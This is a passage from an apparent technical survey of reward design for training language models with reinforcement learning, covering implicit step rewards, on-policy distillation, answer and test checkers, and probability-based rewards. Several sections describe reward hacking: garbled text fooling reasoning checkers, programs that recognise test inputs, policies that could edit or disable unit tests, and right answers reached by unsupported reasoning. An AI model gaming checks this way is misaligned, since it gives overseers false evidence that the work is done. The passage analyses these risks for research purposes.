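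Surprisingly, a reward model that started as a copy of the fine-tuned policy gave much better results than one trained in advance. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because the copy learned only from the policy's own solutions. The reward model's size and loss function mattered little. Reward models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average accuracies of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 percent, and DPO's loss worked about as well as cross-entropy.

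Updating doesn't correct the outcome labels, though, so each update would still teach the reward model to favour the tokens of solution B.

### Token credit or a second outcome score

PRIME is meant to improve credit assignment, but one of its own ablations suggests that much of the gain has another source. Cui and colleagues also tried the running total of token rewards, q, as a baseline instead of a reward. The two versions are

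as a reward: Aₜ = r_o(y) + r_φ(y) − qₜ₋₁

as a baseline: Aₜ = r_o(y) − qₜ₋₁

The first line is the earlier formula rewritten, because the token rewards from t onward add up to the whole solution's implicit reward, r_φ(y), minus the total before t. The two versions differ only by r_φ(y), which is the same for every token in a solution, so they divide credit among the tokens in the same way.

Even so, the reward version averaged 37.8 percent, compared with 36.6 for the baseline version and 36.0 for REINFORCE without token scores. About two-thirds of the reward version's gain over REINFORCE thus came from adding a second score for the whole solution. These are single runs with small differences, but they make it hard to credit PRIME's results mainly to better judgement of individual steps.

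Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. That guarantee requires the added rewards to sum to the same amount for every solution. In PRIME they sum to r_φ(y), which differs between solutions, so a policy can gain by writing solutions that the reward model overrates. *rePIRL* (2026) identifies a related assumption in PRIME, that the final reward is a log ratio and splits perfectly into rewards for the steps.

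### Taking the reward from the policy itself

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, SPRO, puts the policy itself in the numerator of the log ratio:

Rₜ = Σ_{j≤t} β · log(π_θ(y_j|y_{<j}) / π_ref(y_j|y_{<j}))

At each token position, SPRO takes each solution's Rₜ and subtracts the average Rₜ of all solutions in the group that are at least that long. It then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. If only one solution reaches some position, its extra term there is zero, so a solution gains nothing from this term by being longer than all the others.

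Wu and colleagues argue that a policy close to the best one must give more accurate rewards than a separately trained model. They also prove that any language model is optimal for some reward function. However, neither this proof nor the identity behind implicit rewards guarantees that the reward function favors correct reasoning.

The extra term also may not carry new information. The log ratios of earlier tokens don't depend on which token the policy picks next, so on average they have no effect on that token's update. That leaves the current token's own log ratio, which is the drift penalty with its sign reversed. It further raises the probability of tokens that training has already made more likely, and only the answer check provides evidence about correctness.

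SPRO nevertheless did well in the experiments. In the replication mentioned above, it averaged 36.6 percent, compared with 33.4 for PRIME and 32.3 for GRPO, although nearly half of its lead over PRIME came from OlympiadBench. Its solutions were almost a third shorter than GRPO's, and it reached the same accuracy as GRPO with 29 percent of the GPU time. Entropy stayed high during training with SPRO but collapsed with PRIME.

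The ablations show that the signal is fragile. When Wu and colleagues used the plain log ratio of each token as a reward, accuracy fell from 35.6 percent at step 120 to 11.4 percent at step 160. When they used running totals without comparing them by position, accuracy held until step 400, then dropped from 38.4 to 11.1 percent within 12 steps. With the full method, accuracy was still 39.9 percent at step 596.

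### Whether outcome training already teaches step judgement

SPRO relies on the policy's ability to distinguish its good steps from its bad ones. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can judge steps, by asking them to find the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained without step labels, had average F1 scores of 83.5 and 83.7, compared with 78.3 for the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM.

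This comparison favours the reasoning models, because they can write a long analysis before judging, while the PRM only outputs scores. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 76.7, so a model can also learn the skill without reinforcement learning of its own.

Better evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards based only on final answers and tested it during training. Its ability to find wrong reasoning steps rose along with its accuracy, and on the easier problems it rose faster, mostly in the first 80 training steps.

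They also found that models judge solutions better on problems they can solve. QwQ-32B judged 83 percent of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 72 percent when it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model, the figures were 73 and 31 percent. Difficult problems are harder both to solve and to judge, so this doesn't prove that one skill produces the other.

Feng and colleagues then had the reasoning models choose among their own solutions. With 32 candidates per problem on AIME 2024, QwQ-32B chose a correct solution on 90.0 percent of problems, one problem more than the 86.7 percent reached by both a majority vote and the 72-billion-parameter PRM. On hard problems, the models approved far too many wrong solutions. In one case, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, of which two were right.

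The study supports using an outcome-trained model as a judge that writes out its reasoning. SPRO depends on the model's token probabilities containing the same judgement, which the study doesn't show.

### Two ways to read a score from the same model

Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why by comparing the two types when they share the same starting model, preference data and Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit model adds a small output layer that computes a score from the hidden representation, the list of numbers in which the network encodes the text. The implicit model uses the log ratio as its score.

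Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts a popular explanation, that an implicit model has a harder job because raising a response's score means making the response more probable. They confirmed the result on the task of checking whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to its start, which is much easier than finding such a route. The implicit model was right 99.3 percent of the time and the explicit one 98.0 percent, although the implicit model couldn't produce a single valid route.

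Their own explanation is that implicit models depend too much on exact wording. Suppose training changes only the final layer and leaves the hidden representations h fixed. After one update on a chosen and a rejected response, the explicit score of a new response changes in proportion to

h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

The score rises if the new response's representation is more like the chosen response's. These representations largely encode meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response should rise too.

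For the implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Token probabilities must add up to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the others' total. If training makes "8" more likely after "the price is", it can make "eight" less likely, even though it means the same. In a simplified case with one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model ranks tokens it never saw in training no better than chance, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad.

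In a small experiment, the team trained reward models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases of those replies. Explicit reward models ranked every pair correctly. Implicit reward models ranked only about 2 percent correctly, far below chance, so training had led them to prefer the paraphrases that disagreed.

The results on realistic data depend on what changes between training and testing. The table gives ranking accuracy in percent, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, where guessing would score 50.

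| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New solutions from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Solutions from another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

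Implicit reward models did worse when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. When the subject changed, models trained on chat did about ten points better with the implicit score. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage. The last row is little evidence for or against it, since both kinds of model were close to guessing.

In mathematics, an implicit reward model with near-perfect accuracy on solutions from its own dataset was almost useless on solutions from another. This may help explain why PRIME's reward model did worse when trained on other models' solutions, and why continually updating it helps.

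Explicit reward models also produced larger gaps between the scores of different responses than implicit ones did. Other work by Razin links small gaps to slow progress in reinforcement learning, so implicit reward models may be at a greater disadvantage than their ranking accuracy suggests.

Razin and colleagues scored only complete responses, so their results don't directly measure the accuracy of step scores. The same sensitivity to wording should affect step scores too. It could affect them more, because some errors due to wording may cancel out over a long solution and are less likely to within a short step.

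Even formatting can affect implicit rewards. Jia and colleagues marked the ends of steps with an extra separator for the other PRMs they trained but not for the implicit one, because the added tokens would have changed its rewards.

### Implicit rewards for agents

Agents work in rounds, writing an action such as a search query and then reading the reply. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) gives each action one implicit reward, using the policy's previous version as the reference. It trains the reward model on pairs of complete attempts at the same task, using a loss like DPO's. This training only requires knowing which attempt did better, whereas PRIME needs outcomes that are either right or wrong.

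*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) assigns implicit rewards to whole turns instead of tokens in conversations with users, on tasks such as mathematics tutoring. It cites theoretical work suggesting that token-level implicit rewards can fit their training data well but often generalise poorly, which agrees with Razin and colleagues' findings.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) presents an implicit reward for agents that, unlike earlier ones, doesn't require training a reward model for each task. It also extends the theory to environments that respond unpredictably. In ordinary written reasoning, the text changes only when the policy adds a token, so a log ratio can account for every change in the chance of success. But when a search happens to return a useful page, the agent's chance of success rises even though none of its own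 tokens caused the increase.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also rewards each token with a log ratio, but it replaces the outcome-trained model with a stronger language model, the teacher. The policy, here called the student, writes a solution, and the teacher computes how probable it finds each token. The advantage is

Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ|x, y_{<t}) − log π_S(yₜ|x, y_{<t})

where π_T is the teacher and π_S the student. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, it is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Ordinary distillation trains on text that the teacher wrote, so the student never learns how to continue from its own mistakes.

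Suppose the student has written "12 ÷" in the pens problem. It gives "3" a probability of 0.5 and "2" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.02. The reward is +0.64 for choosing "3" and −3.0 for choosing "2". It therefore penalises Solution B at its first wrong step, even though the final answer is right.

The average of this reward over the student's own choices is the negative of the KL divergence from student to teacher. Its maximum is zero, reached only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The student therefore can't score better on average by finding text to which the teacher assigns too high a probability, as it could with an ordinary reward model. For the same reason, this reward can't by itself teach the student to outperform its teacher.

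Agreement with the teacher is also a narrower goal than correctness, since a correct step that the teacher would rarely write gets a negative score. *Muted Distillation* (2026) notes that the student loses reward for writing what the teacher wouldn't, but not for dropping some of the teacher's approaches. The student can therefore settle on one way of solving a problem.

The most common version scores only the tokens that the student wrote. A more exact version compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes far more memory and computation. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares 16 tokens at each position as a compromise. Comparing probabilities token by token is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, but *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to teachers from other model families.

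The usual update credits each token only for its own agreement with the teacher, not for its effect on later tokens. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) calls this local supervision and reports that it becomes less reliable further into the student's solution, which is a particular concern for long reasoning. One likely reason is that the teacher has to continue from whatever the student wrote. After several wrong steps, the text may be unlike anything the teacher would produce, and the teacher's most probable next token may just continue the mistake.

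*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* attributes failures to learning signals that fade, and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers need to check how reliable the teacher is on text the student generates. PRIME addresses much the same problem by updating its reward model, but in on-policy distillation the teacher normally stays fixed.

Developers have also begun to vary what the teacher scores and which teacher scores it. *Muted Distillation* hides an agent's reasoning from the teacher to train agents that use fewer tokens. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version that sends each problem to a teacher specializing in its subject. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) combines the teacher's signal with an answer check, which can reward a correct solution even when the teacher would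 have solved the problem differently or not at all.

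## Rewards checked against answers, tests and rules

Verifiable rewards come from programs that check answers, code or compliance with written rules. These checks are harder to exploit than most learned scores, but they also make errors.

### From a written answer to a 1 or a 0

For mathematics, the check usually has four steps:

1. Find the final answer in the text. The prompt often asks the policy to put it in a marked place, such as a box.
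2. Rewrite it in a standard form, for example by removing currency signs, units and spare zeros.
3. Test whether the result equals the stored answer, as a string or as a mathematical expression.
4. Return 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

If solution A to the pens problem ends with "$8.00" in a box, the second step turns this into 8, which matches the reference answer. The details vary by benchmark. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) took the last number in the response as the answer to a GSM8K problem, but tried three ways of finding the answer to a MATH problem. A right answer that the program can't find or parse gets 0, like a wrong one.

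For code, the check runs the program on a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Competition problems also have time limits, so a correct but slow program fails. Testing a program on several inputs can check its method more thoroughly than checking a single answer. Suppose the task is to write a function that gives the price of n pens. Solution B's method, n/2 + 2, passes a test with twelve pens but returns 3.5 for three pens, which cost 2 dollars.

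### Tülu 3 and the name

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, comes from Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert and colleagues kept the usual training objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the output. They describe this as a simpler form of earlier methods such as STaR, and note that others had already done it for mathematics alone. They extended it to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a minimum number of words, and made it the last stage of training a general-purpose model.

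The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints. A correct response received a reward of 10 and an incorrect one 0. The size of the reward matters mainly relative to the KL penalty coefficient β, since a reward of 10 with β = 0.05 gives the same objective, apart from scale, as a reward of 1 with β = 0.005.

The table shows scores before and after this stage.

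| Model size | MATH | GSM8K | Constraint following | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 42.0 → 43.7 | 84.3 → 87.6 | 81.1 → 82.4 | 64.4 → 64.8 |
| 70 billion | 62.3 → 63.0 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 76.0 |
| 405 billion | 59.9 → 67.3 | 94.2 → 95.5 | 85.0 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

The gains are modest except on MATH for the largest model, where nearly half of the gain made up for a loss in the preceding DPO stage. Adding a reward model's score to the check made the results noisier, so the team used the check alone.

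Lambert and colleagues also found over-optimisation. When they weakened the KL penalty, the policy drifted further from its starting point and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. The penalty can therefore be useful even with an accurate check, because it protects skills that the check doesn't measure.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 on a much larger scale and released it in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a 671-billion-parameter base model that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. Its reward was the equally weighted sum of two rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer matched the reference or the code passed its tests, and the format reward depended on whether the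 model put its reasoning between a pair of tags.

Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The solutions grew much longer, and words that suggest reflection, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward wasn't based on length or reflection. The base model mattered too. In early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters showed no meaningful improvement on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

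Guo and colleagues decided against outcome and process reward models (PRMs) for reasoning tasks because they had observed that learned reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computation and complicates the training process. They also objected to PRMs because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and label. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale. They accept that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding search, and caution that their own failure with PRMs doesn't prove the approach can't work. They give no figures for their PRM experiments.

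The one case of reward hacking that they document is weak evidence about reward models trained on correctness. In that run, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, fell. But the reward came from a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of replies to prompts that didn't involve reasoning. It scored only the final summary of a response and wasn't trained to judge whether code works. The run shows that optimising for likeable replies can damage reasoning. The collapses that Tao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues recorded are better evidence of what a reward model trained on correctness would do.

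The final DeepSeek-R1 used the same kind of helpfulness reward, but only for general prompts and only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, while rules still scored the reasoning problems. Over that stage, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general replies, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 percent, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. A short period of preference training alongside rule-based rewards did no visible harm.

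### Rewards for format, length and language

Rules can also shape how the policy writes. A format reward trains the policy to make its final answer easy to find and to keep its reasoning separate, so that people can inspect the reasoning.

Length rules are mainly for responses that never finish. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of −10, lower than for a wrong answer, to any response that reached the token limit without ending. DeepSeek set a limit of 32,768 tokens and later doubled it, after which both accuracy and response length jumped. Guo and colleagues point out that PPO in its usual form implicitly penalizes length because it applies the KL penalty at every token. The total penalty therefore tends to grow with the response and may discourage long reasoning.

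DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in one solution. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the reward kept language consistency stable, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. The team accepted the lower coding scores to make the reasoning easier to read.

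These extra rewards can have more influence than their size suggests. Suppose four solutions are all wrong, three are entirely in English and the fourth is 96 percent English. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is tiny here, so the first three get an advantage of +0.58 each and the fourth gets −1.73. The policy therefore learns only style from problems that it always or never solves.

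### Right answers that rules reject

A checker can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Recall is the share of right answers that it accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three widely used rule-based checkers on four sets of mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. Precision was above 99 percent for all three. Recall averaged 86 percent but fell to 78 percent on the hardest set, and it was below 60 percent on general science questions. Recall was also lower for solutions from stronger models.

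The rules failed on answers that needed some interpretation. For example, "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same length of time, and 0.5π and 90° are the same angle. Programmers can add rules for such cases, but they can't foresee all of them.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that another rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models both classified the same 38.5 percent as correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. The 38.5 percent is a share of rejected responses, not of all responses as the abstract states. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, even a checker that has a recall of 86 percent and rejects every wrong answer makes mistakes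 in about 10 of its 40 rejections.

Such mistakes can cause training to favor a bad solution over a good one. Suppose solution A ends in "8 dollars", solution B ends in "8", and the checker accepts only bare numbers. The four rewards are then 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the nonsensical B gets an advantage of +1.73 and the sound A gets −0.58.

They can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from a problem. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based checker rejected every solution to 50 percent of the problems, while language-model judges rejected every solution to only 35 percent. The policy had therefore solved another 15 percent of the problems at least once but learned nothing from them. These were mostly hard problems, where an occasional success is most useful.

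By the end of training, the checker had rejected at least one correct solution to about half of the problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy was exploring more varied ways of writing answers. However, this figure is cumulative, so it could not fall, and its rise doesn't show that rejections became more frequent.

### Learned checkers

A language model that reads both the answer and the reference can recognise matches that rules miss. This is easier than judging without a reference, because the model doesn't have to solve the problem. Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches by giving a small reasoning model only the answers that the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.0 percent on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the rules alone and 57.3 percent when trained with the combination. Training with the combination took about a quarter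 longer.

The small model was not especially accurate. On the training problems, about three in ten of the rejected answers that it accepted were wrong. The policy still improved, perhaps because it didn't find a reliable way to get wrong answers accepted.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to check answers. Its average precision on rejected answers rose from 68 to 73 percent and its recall from 49 to 62 percent, but the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6 percent. Checkers fine-tuned this way scored better on a fixed test but were more vulnerable to reward hacking.

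Huang and colleagues also found that crude patterns, such as empty characters and garbled text, easily fooled every checker that wrote out its reasoning. Checkers that gave a verdict directly were much more robust, and a training run with one of them showed no reward hacking. Among judges without a reference answer, however, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that those that reasoned were safer to train on. A checker that compares two short answers may not need much analysis, and writing one out gives stray text more chances to mislead it.

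Guo and colleagues are more confident. They list having a language model compare answers with a reference as a robust defence against reward hacking, at least for short answers. Their judge was DeepSeek-V3, which is several hundred times larger than Huang and colleagues' small checker, and this may explain the difference. They describe using it to filter solutions for fine-tuning, where the policy has less opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes.

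The benefit of a learned checker also depends on the type of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with rules and training with a model-based checker. The choice made little difference on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference on problems whose answers are complex mathematical objects. However, Huang and colleagues' gain of 2.3 points came from DeepScaleR, so the results are inconsistent even for simple answers.

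### Answer checks beyond mathematics

In many subjects, experts can write a reference answer, but a program can't easily check whether a model's answer matches it. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate that only 60 percent of their school mathematics problems and 45 percent of their college exam questions have a single numerical answer that rules can check. The exam questions cover at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. They were multiple-choice, but the team removed the options so that the policy had to write its own answer.

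To train a checker, the team had a policy answer 40,000 questions four times each while the policy was being trained. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether each answer matched the reference, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate its 160,000 verdicts. The table compares policies trained with this checker and policies trained with a rule. Before training, the policy scored 43.4 percent on mathematics and 15.0 percent on the exam questions.

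| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, checker | Exams, rule | Exams, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

The policy kept improving on the exam questions when trained with the checker but got steadily worse when trained with the rule. On mathematics, the rule came within half a point of the checker at 60,000 questions and then fell far behind. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that learned checkers scale better than rules.

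The rule was a weak baseline, though, because it only checked whether the response contained the reference text, and the mathematics references average 34 to 54 words. It would also reward a policy for listing several possible answers, which might explain some of the decline. The 72-billion-parameter model used to train the checker also graded the final results, so a policy that had learned to exploit their shared errors would have scored well. But Su and colleagues found that this grader agreed closely with GPT-4o, which makes large errors less likely on ordinary answers.

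A soft reward, equal to the checker's estimated probability that the answer matched, raised the exam score from 27.3 to 31.2 percent with the REINFORCE algorithm but made no difference with another algorithm. It didn't help on mathematics, probably because the checker's probabilities were already close to 0 or 1.

### How much label noise training tolerates

A checker is only as good as its stored answers, some of which are wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) deliberately replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer in a chosen share of 2,048 training problems. In the pens problem, the stored answer might become 24, which would give D an advantage of +1.73 and the other three solutions −0.58 each.

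Most models trained with up to 30 percent of the answers corrupted did nearly as well as with clean answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70 percent corrupted, but Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50 percent. On mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same at every level of corruption, which suggests that Llama fitted wrong answers as easily as right ones.

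Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned before reinforcement learning. Qwen had been trained on far more mathematics. When the team trained a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on written reasoning, it also improved with 70 percent of the answers corrupted.

This tolerance doesn't extend to every kind of error. The corrupted answers were scattered across the problems, so no single habit would earn the reward on all of them. But a checker that accepts garbled text makes the same mistake on every problem, so a policy that learns to produce such text can earn full reward on all of them. A checker with a low error rate can therefore do more harm than a set of stored answers with many mistakes.

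### What a perfect answer check misses

Solution B still earns a reward of 1 even when the references are correct and the checker makes no errors. A learned checker may not even receive the solution's steps, since Su and colleagues gave theirs only the last line of each solution.

Multiple-choice questions make this worse because guessing often works. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. On a hard problem, a lucky guess gets the same large advantage as a rare sound solution. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because they are hard to check with rules.

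Rahman and colleagues trained models on only eight problems, so memorising the answers was easy. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached nearly its highest reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for a Qwen mathematics model half its size. But Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 10.8 points, while Qwen's rose by 29.7. Using a language model to check each response, the researchers found that many of Llama's right answers came with reasoning that didn't support them.

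Ye and colleagues found fewer flawed solutions after training with an answer check than before it, possibly because memorising is less effective on larger and more varied sets of problems. The starting model matters too. Fine-tuning Llama on written reasoning before reinforcement learning increased the share of responses whose reasoning supported the answer, while fine-tuning on final solutions alone helped less.

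### Weak tests

Unit tests have a similar gap, because a program can pass them and still be wrong on inputs they don't cover. If the only test of the pens function uses twelve pens, B's method passes, and so does a function that returns 8 for every input. A policy that can see the tests could also write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem.

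Hiding the tests makes such special cases harder to write, but the tests still have to be good. DeepSeek used hidden tests for its competition problems. More than 7,600 of these came from two sites that didn't publish their tests, so the team had a language model write programs to generate test inputs, including very large ones meant to make inefficient programs exceed the time limit. The team then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept sets of tests that caught known incorrect submissions. This selection favours tests that detect mistakes people have already made, and a policy in training may make different ones.

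Rewarding repairs to existing software is riskier. DeepSeek also used 8,000 bug-fixing problems, in which the policy had to make a project's failing unit tests pass. Most of these problems were presumably too varied for the kind of test generator described above. A project's own tests may cover little more than the reported bug, so a narrow patch can pass while breaking something else. A policy that can edit files freely could also change or disable the tests, so developers need to keep them out of its reach. The tests are also slow to run, which Guo and colleagues give as the reason they did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering.

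Written constraints are even easier to satisfy without doing the task well. A script that counts the words in a reply doesn't measure the reply's quality. Lambert and colleagues report over-optimisation on their constraint prompts, where the policy only had to pass the script's checks.

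## Rewards drawn from reference texts and unlabelled corpora

When no rule can reliably check an answer against a reference, as with a whole proof, a trainer can base the reward on the probability the policy assigns to the reference. The policy generates its reasoning and an answer, and the trainer replaces that answer with the reference. The policy then assigns a probability to each token of the reference, and reasoning that makes those tokens more probable earns a higher reward.

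### The probability of a known answer

Suppose the stored answer to the pens problem is "8 dollars", and each word is one token. The table gives made-up probabilities after different reasoning, including a version of solution A that writes all prices in "USD".

| Reasoning | "8" | "dollars" | Product | Mean | Mean minus 0.55, at least 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.55 | – |
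| A | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| A, in "USD" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0 |

The product is the probability of the whole answer. It falls by two-thirds when the policy merely puts more probability on a different word for the currency, while the mean falls by one-third. But the mean also gives C nearly half the maximum score despite its wrong price, because "dollars" is easy to predict after any number.

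Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, used the mean of the token probabilities as the reward instead of their product. They point out that raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, however little it changes the answer as a whole. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.4 percent on TheoremQA, a set of science questions, before training. Training with the mean raised its score to 55.4 percent, while training with the product lowered it to 33.5 percent.

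Yu and colleagues made two corrections. The first, shown in the table's last column, subtracts the score the reference gets without any reasoning and sets negative results to zero. Under GRPO, the subtraction alone would change nothing, because the same amount comes off every rollout for a question. The 2.7 points they gained on TheoremQA from this correction would have to come from the cut-off at zero, or from chance. The second correction drops questions whose rollouts all get similar rewards, using a threshold that moves with the recent average spread of rewards.

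The training set contained 77,000 questions from many subjects, excluding mathematics. The table gives the Qwen model's average accuracy on four general benchmarks, and its average across all seven benchmarks when three in mathematics are included.

| Reward | General | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| VeriFree (product, answers under seven tokens) | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| Learned checker (General Reasoner) | 54.8 | 52.0 |
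| Rule | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 56.1 | 53.6 |

RLPR beats the rule by one point on the Qwen model, 3.8 points on a Llama model and 0.7 on a small Gemma model. Most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen model therefore doesn't depend on the probability reward. A direct test of the scores against human judgements, on 50 mathematical and 50 general questions, gives stronger evidence for that reward. On the general questions, the rule ranked a right response above a wrong one only slightly more often than chance (0.61, where chance is 0.5), and a learned checker reached 0.69. The probability reward did better than both, even when a model with only 0.5 billion parameters computed it.

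When Yu and colleagues combined the probability reward with a rule-based reward on mathematics problems, accuracy rose by four points on TheoremQA and fell by one on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. They conclude that the probability reward also helps in subjects with checkable answers, which seems too favourable a reading of mixed results.

### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, derive a similar reward from probability theory. The training data contain a question x and a reference answer a*, but not the reasoning c that connects them, so they treat c as a hidden variable. The policy's overall probability of giving the reference answer is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

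π(a*|x) = E[π(a*|x, c)]

The aim is to raise the logarithm of this average, but sampling doesn't give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Jensen's inequality offers a way round this, since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

log π(a*|x) ≥ E[log π(a*|x, c)]

The right-hand side is a lower bound that a trainer can estimate from samples. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write two pieces of reasoning, one that gives the reference a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1. The true log-probability is log 0.5, or −0.69, and the bound is −1.20. Averaging the probabilities from several samples before taking the logarithm tightens the bound, to −0.95 with two samples.

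The method, called JEPO, maximises the bound with a two-part update. The first part is reinforcement learning on the reasoning, with log π(a*|x, c) as the reward. The second is supervised training that makes the reference answer more probable given the reasoning the policy wrote.

JEPO uses the probability of the whole answer, which failed for Yu and colleagues. Tang and colleagues report that dividing the logarithm of this probability by the answer's length ruined training on proofs. The two findings may be compatible because JEPO uses the logarithm, where an improbable token subtracts from the score instead of multiplying it towards zero, and because it rescales its advantages and limits them to between −1 and 1.

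On MATH, where rule-based answer checks work well, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with JEPO did about as well on held-out problems as one trained with such a check. The checker couldn't handle at least 40 percent of the 22,000 training problems in a second dataset, Numina. On Numina, JEPO did slightly better than the answer check when a language model helped grade the results, and slightly worse when grading relied on the rule alone. A combination that used JEPO only when no rollout passed the check did well on both measures.

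For proofs, Tang and colleagues measured only the probability that the trained model assigned to the reference proofs in a test set. JEPO beat supervised fine-tuning on this measure, but nobody graded any proofs that the model wrote. In their Numina experiments, training with the answer check improved accuracy without making the reference answers more probable, so a model may also come to assign reference proofs a higher probability without getting better at writing proofs.

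Removing the supervised part made the results on proofs clearly worse. On short answers, a small weight on this part worked better. Tang and colleagues suspect that a large weight teaches the policy to memorise the answer regardless of the reasoning before it.

### Predicting the next token after reasoning

Both methods still need questions with reference answers. Ordinary text has neither, but the next token at each position can serve as the answer. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues use the term "data-centric" only for this kind of reward.

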